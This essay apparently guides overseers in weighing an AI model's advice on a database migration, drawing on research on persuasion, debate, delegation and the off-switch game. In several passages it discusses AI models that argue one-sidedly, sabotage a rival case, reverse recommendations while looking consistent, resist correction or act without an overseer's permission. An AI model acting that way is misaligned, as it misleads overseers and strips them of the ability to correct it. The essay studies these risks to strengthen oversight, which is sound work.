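The average weight of advice measures how much people use advice, but not whether they use the right advice. Suppose the engineer responds to her model as people did to one AI on the income task, accepting 59% of the right choices she disagreed with and 51% of the wrong ones. In the 34 disagreements per hundred migrations, she would accept about 16 of the model's 27 right choices and between 3 and 4 of its 7 wrong ones.

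She would then follow the model in about 57% of their disagreements, although it is right in 79% of them, so by that measure she trusts it too little. But she would accept half of its mistakes. She would choose the better plan in about 82 of the hundred migrations, compared with 70 on her own and 90 if she always followed the model.

Encouraging her to trust the model more would help, but it would also make her accept more of its mistakes. To do better than the model, she would have to reject more wrong choices than right ones. There are only 7 wrong choices, so even if she rejected all of them, she could reject at most 6 of the 27 right ones and still do better. She needs something that distinguishes the two groups, such as a trial run or a look at the scheduled jobs. Her sense that B looks worse isn't enough, because B looked worse to her in all 34 cases.

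### Learning from moves that looked poor

In Go and chess, experts have had years to study machine moves they would once have rejected. Go teachers used to warn against invading a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, but professionals adopted the move after AI programs began to play it. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their moves improved markedly after AI programs surpassed people. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than earlier new moves. The researchers used an AI program to judge quality, so "better" means closer to what a machine would choose. That standard is reasonable in Go because the machines beat the best human players.

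In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether four top chess grandmasters could learn from the program AlphaZero. The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions where AlphaZero had used an unfamiliar idea. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and the continuations it had calculated, and tried new positions that involved the same ideas. All four improved, but with so few players, some of the gain may have come from practice or chance.

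These players could learn from more than the machine's choice of move. They could follow its continuations, try the rejected move themselves and see which side came out ahead, as many times as they liked. The engineer usually sees the migration carried out only one way, so if plan B goes well, she still won't know whether plan A would have gone better.

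## When the model argues for its choice

The engineer can also ask the model to explain its choice, and it will write two pages in favour of plan B. Those pages may contain something she can use, such as the billing job that runs at two every morning. But the model wrote them after picking B, and it chose what to include.

### Selected evidence

An argument supports B only to the extent that the model would have been less likely to find an equally good one if B were the worse plan. Suppose twenty facts about the company's systems bear on the choice, and each independently has a 75% chance of favouring the better plan. A colleague with no stake in the choice looks up two of them at random and reports that both favour B. The chance of that is 9 in 16 if B is better and 1 in 16 if A is better. This 9-to-1 ratio raises a credence in B from 30% to 79%.

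Now suppose the model reads all twenty facts and tells the engineer about two that favour B. If B is better, the model can almost always find two. But if A is better, about five of the twenty will still favour B, and the model can find at least two in 97.6% of cases. The same two true facts now favour B by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02 to 1, which would raise a 30% credence in B to 30.5%.

The model's choice still counts as evidence, and it had already brought the engineer to 79%. If she also treated the argument as 9-to-1 evidence, she would reach 97%, but the argument should raise her only to about 80%.

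She may not know whether the model reports facts as it comes across them, as the colleague did, or searches for support. Suppose she is 80% sure that it does the first. The two facts are then worth about 2.7 to 1. Even a modest chance of a one-sided search removes most of an argument's force, because a source that searches for support nearly always finds a good case.

A short argument for B can even count against it. If the engineer asks the model for every fact that favours B, and the model tries its best but finds only two out of twenty, the other eighteen presumably favour A.

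### How persuasive models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, talked for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

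| Persuader | Shift toward the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

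The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

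Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that does little to help an overseer who has to decide the same afternoon. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

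Persuasion is much weaker when nobody has asked for the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when a conversation gave it a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

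One reason is that the subject never came up for 40% of the first group. But even when it did, people moved only about 0.07 standard deviations. Those whose conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but moved no further. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversations.

An engineer who asks the model to defend plan B is starting the kind of conversation that shifts people's views. Her view would probably shift much less if the model only slipped remarks about the merits of staged copies into other work. The comparison with basic income isn't exact, because that topic rarely comes up in ordinary use, while migration plans might be part of her work every day.

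### How much it means to be convinced

The model's arguments may sway the engineer about as much when they are wrong as when they are right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz with two possible answers to each question. People working alone were right 70% of the time. They were right 82% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, and 55% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

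People working alone were 2.4 times as likely to choose an answer when it was right as when it was wrong. After Claude had argued for the answer, they were only 1.8 times as likely to, so their agreement was weaker evidence that the answer was right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI was only about 1.1 times as likely to persuade people when it argued for a true answer as when it argued for a false one.

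After quiz takers had seen through one of Claude's wrong arguments, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. But they could learn to be careful only because they sometimes knew the answer.

On harder material, a model can be about as persuasive when it argues for a falsehood as when it argues for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed then argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false, yet participants thought the arguments in favour were stronger. Only very large changes of mind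 favoured the truth, with belief moving by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against a theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Telling the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments helped. Its case for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its case against one stayed about as effective. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model declined to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it still persuaded some people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as a model can pick two facts out of twenty to support B.

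Some models won't argue for every position they are given. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. If the engineer's model behaved like that, its willingness to argue for B would be evidence for B. She can test this by asking a fresh copy to make the best case for A. The case for B is almost no evidence if the two cases are equally good, and stronger evidence if the case for A is plainly weaker, provided that the model was really trying. Asking a different model is safer, since the same model could deliberately write a weak case for A to get B chosen.

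### Consultancy and debate

Researchers have built formal tests around this idea. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it before deciding. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. Experimenters usually assign the sides, so a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, as the engineer's model did when it chose B. In open debate, one model chooses its answer and a second argues against it.

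Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared all four on nine sets of questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were mostly weaker models. When sides were assigned, judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy on every set. Consultancy is a weak baseline here, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is an unusually bad adviser. Debate made judges more accurate than answering the questions alone when the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't. On other questions, debate helped little or not at all.

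The open versions are closer to the engineer's situation. Under open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A judge like that approves B just as readily when A is better, so the approval adds no information beyond the model's choice. Under open debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and right ones slightly more often. With debate, the engineer would do better than always following the model only if she rejected more wrong choices than right ones, which is hard when the model is right in 27 of their 34 disagreements.

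Debate can help even when both sides select their evidence. Suppose that of the twenty facts, fifteen favour B and five favour A. If each debater mentions only two, the arguments look equally strong. But if they have to keep producing new facts until they run out, the engineer hears fifteen for B and five for A, which favours B by nearly 60,000 to 1 under the assumptions above. Real facts overlap, so the true figure would be far lower. She would also need to be able to check that each fact is true and relevant, or the debater who was better at making up points would last longer.

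### Did any method beat following the model?

The most relevant experiments with human judges are in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who could question a model outperformed both the model and unaided people. In conversations about factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and people did best when they sent none. That fits a strategy of answering when you know and following the model otherwise, but not the original explanation that people exposed the model's mistakes by cross-examining it. The pattern isn't proof, because harder questions might also have led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where the strategy would have been little use.

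They then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The model's answers were correct 75% of the time, and people knew that it was usually right.

In the first study, 192 people each asked GPT-3.5 about four questions. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which the model had written to help them check its answer.

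| Help from the model | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 69% | 75% |
| Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% | 75% |
| Written answer, then research | 74% | 75% |
| Written answer and points to check, then research | 73% | 75% |

None of the four methods beat accepting the model's answer, and people who only talked with the model did clearly worse. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which such a method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Jain and colleagues did beat their fact-checking model, but they asked people only about the sentences where the model was least confident, and showed them its evidence without its verdict.

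People could partly tell when the model was wrong. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that conversations in the first experiment typically multiplied people's odds on the model's answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. The overall factor was about 3.8, slightly more than the 3 that a source with 75% accuracy justifies. People who had read arguments for both answers moved less toward the model and were more accurate when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but its result agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found for open debate.

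In the second experiment, doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many took finding nothing against the answer as confirmation that it was right. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Specialists who reviewed the questions the model got wrong thought only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-specialist toward the right answer.

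Finding no flaw in a plan is strong evidence for it only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose the engineer would find a flaw in plan B 20% of the time if B were worse. Finding none should raise her credence that B is better from 79% to 83%. If she would have found a flaw 90% of the time, finding none should raise her credence to 97%. When the model tells her where to look, she also has to consider whether it would have pointed her toward its own mistakes.

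These experiments used simple methods, older models and people without specialist training, so they don't show that this kind of oversight must fail. Still, no one should rely on a better method until it outperforms simply deferring to the model.

### Ignoring arguments the overseer cannot check

One response is to let an argument count only where the overseer can check it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, turn this into an exact rule. The model can say whatever it likes, and its explanations can guide her questions, but only checks that she carries out count as evidence. A failed check means rejection. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by

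1 / [1 − c(1 − q)]

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim would pass the check if she did it correctly, and c is the lowest chance that she does it correctly. If she accepts the claim only when the product reaches 20, the chance that she ever accepts a false claim is at most 1 in 20, however cleverly the model argues.

Suppose each check would expose a false claim at least half the time, so q is 50%. If she never makes a mistake, each pass doubles the evidence and five passes are enough. If she may get one check in ten wrong, each pass multiplies the evidence by only 1.8 and she needs six. A mistaken check can also make her reject a true claim. With six checks, the rule guarantees only a 53% chance that she accepts a true claim, even if the model answers every question properly.

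Weak checks make the rule impractical. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser has to decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The schedule has to meet twenty requirements. If she checks one at random each time, a pass multiplies the odds that the schedule is free of conflicts by only about 1.05. She would need 59 passes, so she would do better to check all twenty requirements once.

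Overseers can't check many of the arguments a model gives. The model may say that the new server will cope with the extra load because of how its storage software behaves, and the engineer may be unable to tell whether that is true. She can then ignore the argument, but her credence in B should stay at 79%, where it was before the model explained itself. If she went back to her original 30% because she couldn't assess the explanation, she would be ignoring the evidence that the model's choice gave her.

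In an ordinary disagreement, ignoring the argument therefore changes little, because the model's choice alone already makes her think B is probably better. Ignoring it matters when she was nearly certain of A. If she was 95% sure of A, the choice alone raises her credence in B to only 32%. An argument that really favoured B by 9 to 1 would raise it further, to 81%, so by ignoring such arguments she would sometimes wrongly keep favouring A when the model had found something important.

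Suppose she is 95% sure of A in each of a thousand migrations, her confidence is calibrated, and her evidence is separate from the model's. B is better in 50 of them. A model with 90% accuracy picks B in 45 of those 50 and, by mistake, in 95 of the other 950. If the model reports facts as the neutral colleague did, and she switches to B whenever it offers two facts in B's favour, she switches rightly about 25 times and wrongly about 6 times. If she ignores its arguments instead, she makes about 19 fewer correct choices.

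If the model instead searches for facts that support its choice, it will have two such facts nearly every time. The overseer would then make 45 right switches and about 93 wrong ones, a net loss of 48. If right and wrong switches matter equally, she does better to ignore the arguments unless she is more than about 71% sure that the model reports what it finds even when that counts against its choice.

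Before the engineer ignores an argument, she can ask the model to turn it into a prediction. If the storage software behaves as the model says, a trial copy under heavy load should finish within a stated time. She can run that trial without understanding the software, and the result doesn't depend on how well the model writes.

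## Whether to let the choice stand

In an ordinary disagreement, where the engineer was 70% confident in A and allowed a small chance that the model was misaligned, its choice brought her to 76% confidence in B. She still has to decide whether to let the model go ahead. Suppose plan B gains a day over plan A if it is the better plan but loses four days if it is the worse one, because corrupted records take a long time to repair. On average, running B instead of A would gain her:

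0.76 × 1 − 0.24 × 4 = 0.76 − 0.96 = −0.20 days

The overseer should block B even though she thinks it would probably turn out better. B is worth running only if her credence that it would turn out better exceeds loss/(loss + gain). With a possible loss of four days and a possible gain of one, that threshold is 80%, and her credence is below it. If the possible loss were three days, the threshold would fall to 75%, and she should allow B without changing her mind about either plan.

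The calculation assumes that the model picked the plan more likely to turn out better, regardless of the possible loss. Before blocking B, the engineer should tell the model about the four days and ask again. An aligned model that understands the stakes would pick B only if it were more than 80% confident that B was better, so if it picks B again, she should become more confident in B.

The chance of misalignment matters more to this decision than to her opinion of the plans. In the same disagreement, there was a 74% chance that the model knew better, a 19% chance that it had made a mistake and a 7% chance that it was misaligned. If an honest mistake would lose only one day, B looks well worth running unless a misaligned model would use it to do serious damage. If that damage would exceed about eight days' work, the 7% chance of misalignment outweighs everything else and she should block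 B.

### Undoing mistakes and waiting

The engineer can sometimes make plan B acceptable without learning anything about it. If she keeps the old database intact for a month, so that a failed migration loses one day instead of four, running B gains 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 days on average. This only works if the backup protects against the failure she is worried about. It wouldn't help if B exposed customers' records, or if the model could delete the backup.

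She can also wait. If she blocks B today, she can usually still allow it next week, but she may not be able to undo it once it has run. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Suppose a trial run would never fail a good plan and would expose a bad one 80% of the time. If she runs B only after it passes, a bad plan gets through in 4.8% of cases. If a good plan would save her one day and a bad one would lose her four, her average gain is 0.76 − 0.048 × 4 = 0.57 days, compared with zero if she uses plan A. If a day's delay is as bad as any other lost day, she should therefore be willing to delay the migration by up to about half a day for the trial.

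If the backup limits the loss to one day, the trial raises her average gain only from 0.52 to 0.71 days, so it is worth only a much shorter delay. The trial has no value if she would make the same decision whatever the result.

### Delegating to a model with different values

Approving one migration is a much smaller step than letting the model decide every migration from now on. Herrmann and colleagues work out what the engineer would need in order to prefer the model's decision whatever the options were. If she and the model value outcomes the same way, she needs total trust in its estimates. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter.

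Let x and y be any two options, u the engineer's values and v the model's. Let k be a complete description of what the model believes and wants. Under their Theorem 3.4, she should be willing to delegate every decision exactly when, for every k she considers possible:

if E_π[u(x) | k] > E_π[u(y) | k], then E_k[v(x)] > E_k[v(y)]

E_π stands for her expectations, here after she has learned k, and E_k for the model's. The model must share every strict preference she would have if she knew everything it believed and wanted. She can favour A now while the model favours B, as long as learning what lay behind its choice would lead her to favour B too.

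The proof shows how a single difference would hurt her. Suppose that for some k she would prefer x, but the model would choose y. Then there is a possible decision between two options that lead to x and y respectively if k is true, and to the same result otherwise. Delegating that decision can only make her worse off. The proof requires a range of options wide enough to include such a decision and a model that is certain of its own beliefs and values, along with two more technical conditions.

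Few pairs of agents agree this closely, but the decisions on which they would differ may never come up. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain. A woman is 50% confident that it will rain, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it does, at a price she doesn't know yet. Her adviser is 60% confident of rain whenever it is going to rain and 40% confident whenever it isn't. At a price of 50 cents, he would buy only when rain was coming, which gains her 25 cents on average. He would always buy at 10 cents and never at 90 cents, as she would. Whatever the price, she does at least as well on average by letting him decide. They still don't fully agree, because if she learned that he was 60% confident, she would be certain of rain and willing to pay 90 cents, while he would refuse.

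Those two want the same thing. In another of the paper's examples, Bob's values differ from Alice's. Alice can open a box or leave it shut. It holds −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, so opening it gains her $2 on average. Bob can first look into a different box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to $2.33. But half the time he values opening the box at $4 more than she does, and half the time at $3 less. He therefore sometimes chooses the option that is worse for her, which lowers her average to $1.92, so she should decide for herself. If his values always differed from hers by less than a dollar, the difference would never change his choice, and she should let him decide despite the misalignment.

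Delegation can also change which options are available. Herrmann and colleagues call the options an agent can access its reach. Suppose Alice and Bob now have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can get only three kinds of box, worth $2, $0 and $0 to someone who decides well. Bob can get those three and two more, worth $2.50 and $5. If each kind available to a person is equally likely to come up, Alice averages $0.67 and Bob $1.90, so she should be willing to pay him up to $1.23 per decision. She could gain even by delegating to someone who wanted to hurt her, if his worst option were better than her best.

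Greater reach can also be a danger. An AI may be able to manipulate people in ways a person couldn't, or may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never face. If the engineer's model runs plan B from an administrator account, it can do far more than the plan requires. She can approve the plan but limit the model's reach, for instance by giving it an account that can read the old database and write only to the new one.

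Herrmann and colleagues also simulated people who repeatedly chose between deciding for themselves and delegating, and who learned from the results. The simulated people generally settled on the better policy, but the researchers caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### Limiting how many cases the model can affect

An overseer who can't tell whether a model is aligned can still limit how much the model decides. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a hospital that knows a risky treatment works for 40% of patients but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it counts as +1, treating one who doesn't counts as −1, and not treating counts as zero. Without further information, the hospital should treat nobody, for a payoff of zero.

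The hospital then tells an AI which patients have a certain attribute (40% do) and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The hospital treats them and gets a payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but a hostile AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the other patients do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the hospital knows. The hospital treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom need it, and gets a payoff of −0.6.

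Checking the AI's report against the known data therefore doesn't prevent the AI from reversing every recommendation. The hospital can limit the harm by choosing a rarer attribute. If only 19% of patients have it, a hostile AI could still get those patients treated wrongly. But to get the other 81% treated, it would have to report that at least half of them, or more than 40% of all patients, need treatment, which the hospital knows is false. Because the AI can now affect only 19% of patients, the most harm a hostile AI can do and the most good an aligned AI can do are both 0.19.

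| What the hospital tells the AI | Payoff if the AI is aligned | Payoff if it is hostile | Best choice if the chance of hostility is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that 40% of patients have | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 33% |
| An attribute that just under 20% have | about 0.2 | about −0.2 | 33% to 50% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 50% |

The last column assumes that the attribute is as informative as possible and that the AI is either perfectly aligned or as harmful as it can be without being caught. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs and repeated decisions to future work. A model that picks whatever scores well on uptime is between the two extremes, since it isn't selecting for options that make the engineer's customers worse off.

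The engineer can limit the model more directly. If the company has a hundred databases to move, she can let the model choose the plan for ten of them. Each wrong choice of B wastes four days, so she can lose at most 40 days, compared with 400 if the model chose for all of them. This works only if a bad choice damages nothing beyond its own database. If one plan gives the model administrator access to every server, limiting it to ten migrations does not limit the harm.

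### Whether the model would accept a veto

So far, the engineer's veto has worked because the model proposes B and waits for her answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a model would have a reason to wait. In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

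Suppose the model doesn't know how much the engineer minds two hours of slow service during plan B. It thinks there is an 80% chance that she hardly minds, so that B would be worth 10 hours to her, and a 20% chance that she minds a great deal, so that B would be worth −20. If it goes ahead, it expects B to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours. If it waits, and she approves B only when B is good for her, it expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours. The model does better by letting her overrule it. In general, if U is the value of the action to the person:

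E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting for a person who always decides correctly, and the right side is the value of the best choice the model can make on its own. Waiting is strictly better whenever the model thinks U could be either positive or negative. For the same reason, free information never has negative value to someone who uses it well.

The advantage of waiting can disappear if the person makes mistakes. If the engineer judges B correctly 70% of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4 hours, barely more than going ahead. If the model is also 95% sure that she hardly minds the slow service, going ahead is worth 8.5 hours and waiting only about 6.4, so even an aligned model would do better without her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.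 Making a model less sure of people's wishes gives it more reason to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many options.

The result also assumes that the model is trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting a model to do this as a difficult open problem itself. A model that optimizes only its uptime score gains nothing from the engineer's veto. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a model unsure of people's preferences might not value learning about them, or might not expect its overseer's decision to reveal them.

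Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more general objection, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents with replies from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Yudkowsky argues that a model can refuse to be switched off, learn all it can about what people want, and then act on its conclusion. If its method of learning is flawed, that conclusion will be wrong, and the model will still have no incentive to let anyone correct it.

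Russell replies that a model would become certain of a terrible goal only if it had ruled out the right one from the start. Until then, it would act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answers that even without certainty, the model will stop asking once it expects to learn nothing more, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself beforehand. They disagree about whether a model could form a view of human preferences that no further evidence would correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that supports part of Yudkowsky's concern, since even within this framework, a model that starts with wrong assumptions about a person's values or rationality can resist correction.

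The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the model knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the model knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth zero.

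| Her computer | Value of running version 1 code | Value of running version 2 code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the model always waits for permission, the overseer can't tell which version of the code it has. Her best rule is to refuse when her computer is version 1 and approve when it is version 2, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the model runs version 1 code immediately and asks only about version 2 code. She then knows that any request is about version 2 code, and she approves it only if her computer is also version 2. The average payoff rises to 1.75, even though the model sometimes acts without permission and is occasionally wrong.

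An aligned model can therefore have a good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational overseer. Garber and colleagues prove that if the model can tell the overseer everything it has observed, there is again a best policy in which it always waits. But letting the model send only a few more messages, or giving the overseer better information, sometimes makes it best for the model to wait less often.

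The overseer may still want to insist on a veto. Always waiting loses 0.75 points per task if the model is aligned. With a 5% chance of misalignment, the veto is worth that loss if it would prevent more than about 14 points of harm, on average, when the model is misaligned.

Reviewing every action also takes time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for each question and another for each check, so asking and checking help only when the correction is worth more than the two penalties combined. The engineer might reasonably let the model choose the order for copying the tables but require permission before it deletes anything.

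### Deferring on nearly everything

Some people expect to hand over far more than migrations. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing the risks from AI and making strategic decisions. He thinks this will become hard to avoid as AIs improve, because checking their work will be too slow and people will eventually be unable to contain a misaligned AI.

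Greenblatt's first condition is that the AIs are not scheming, or secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also be aligned well enough to do their best on work that nobody can check, and wise enough to make good decisions where feedback is poor or absent. They must remain corrigible, which means they accept modification and shutdown through an official process and don't try to seize power. All of these conditions must hold while thousands of copies or more do the equivalent of years or decades of human work.

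Greenblatt doesn't require the first such AIs to be perfect. He hopes that good enough AIs will make their successors better aligned and wiser, so that small initial faults shrink over time. He would hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, since more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. People can also start by deferring on particular tasks while keeping control of the rest. The AIs should leave long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the world, to humans.

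He is fairly confident that something like this self-correction is possible, but doesn't know how it would work or how hard it would be to achieve. If the first AIs started out well and had about a month's lead over outside dangers, he would give them perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. That estimate leaves out the chance of a bad start. Tests would have to show how AIs behave on tasks that people can't check and can't safely run even once. He expects such tests to help developers improve the AIs, but not to provide high assurance. Scheming could also make the results meaningless, and his testing proposal assumes that someone has already ruled it out.

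Greenblatt considers deferring in a rush hugely risky and would much rather have more time. But if no one can get more time, he thinks deferring is probably the best strategy available. People should defer once they expect it to go better than the alternatives, though he warns that the risk could still be extreme at that point. The engineer could face the same problem if her old server began to fail. Once the delay or damage made plan A worse by more than a fifth of a day, she should run plan B, even though B would be no safer than when she blocked it.

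## Learning from a record of disagreements

After each migration, the engineer can see how the plan she ran turned out. If she records these results, she can replace her assumption that the model is right in 79% of their disagreements with a measured rate.

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* distinguishes two ways of revising trust in a source. In outcome-based revision, the listener compares the source's reports with what turned out to be true. In belief-based revision, she compares them with what she already believes, so a report she finds unlikely lowers her trust. The models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson are both belief-based.

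### How belief-based revision can entrench a mistake

Belief-based revision works only as well as the overseer's own judgment. Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that the model is a perfect judge, and thinks that if it isn't, it picks between the two plans at random. In each of 20 migrations, she is 70% confident in her favourite plan. If her confidence is calibrated, a perfect judge will agree with her about 14 times, and her trust in the model will rise to 95%. But if she is right only half the time, a perfect judge will agree with her about 10 times, and her trust will fall to 41%. After another 20 such migrations it will fall to 11%, even though the model has never made a mistake. If she checked the outcomes, she would see that the model was right in every disagreement.

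The same thing can happen to a group. In simulations for *The Temporal Dynamics*, 50 listeners tried to work out whether a claim was true, using evidence that was right 66% of the time, and could share their opinions once they were confident enough. Groups that revised their trust in their sources got closer to the truth at first, but groups that never revised it later overtook them. In some runs, the listeners who revised their trust split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs. Those convinced of the falsehood came to distrust the sources of true reports so much that they counted those reports as evidence for the opposite. When the evidence was right 80% or 90% of the time, the groups with fixed trust no longer visibly overtook the others.

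Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither belief-based model solves the problem of judging a source that has no record of past success. Simulated listeners who knew that nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true relied on that knowledge so heavily that they almost ignored the reports.

### Keeping the record

The engineer could keep an outcome-based record as follows.

1. Before seeing the model's choice, she writes down which plan she prefers and how confident she is.
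2. She writes down what each explanation for a disagreement would predict. For example, if the model is following the uptime score, it will pick the plan with less downtime. She also decides how she will judge which plan was better, and when.
3. She asks the model and records its choice, along with the model's version and the wording of her request.
4. When the result is known, she scores it by the standard she set.
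5. She works out how often the model wins, counting only the disagreements.

She needs to record her rating first because the model's choice will change it, and she may later remember having been less sure of A than she was. The predictions let her learn about the model's aims as well as its accuracy. Suppose the model turns out to be wrong in four disagreements, and each time it had picked the plan with the higher uptime score. If its mistakes had nothing to do with uptime and were equally likely to favour either plan, the chance of all four favouring the higher-scoring plan would be 1 in 16.

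Counting agreements would make the record look better, but it wouldn't help the engineer decide whom to follow when she and the model differ. As before, a model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right in only 79% of the disagreements. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) similarly separates cases in which the user would have decided differently without the AI from those in which it changed nothing. The engineer can use her written ratings to tell which cases are which. She should still keep the agreements in the record, because the ones that turn out badly reveal errors she shares with the model.

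Experiments support the fourth step. In the study by Jones and colleagues, only people who learned the correct answers relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. The other steps rest on an argument about how to avoid hindsight and count the right cases.

### What 16 wins out of 20 would show

Suppose the engineer starts with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every win rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After the model wins 16 of 20 disagreements, Bayes' rule gives each possible win rate x a weight proportional to x¹⁶(1 − x)⁴. The average of the resulting distribution is:

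estimated win rate = (wins + 1) / (disagreements + 2) = 17/22 = 77%

There is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between roughly 58% and 92%. The model is therefore very likely to be the better judge when it disagrees with the overseer, but it could be only slightly better or far better.

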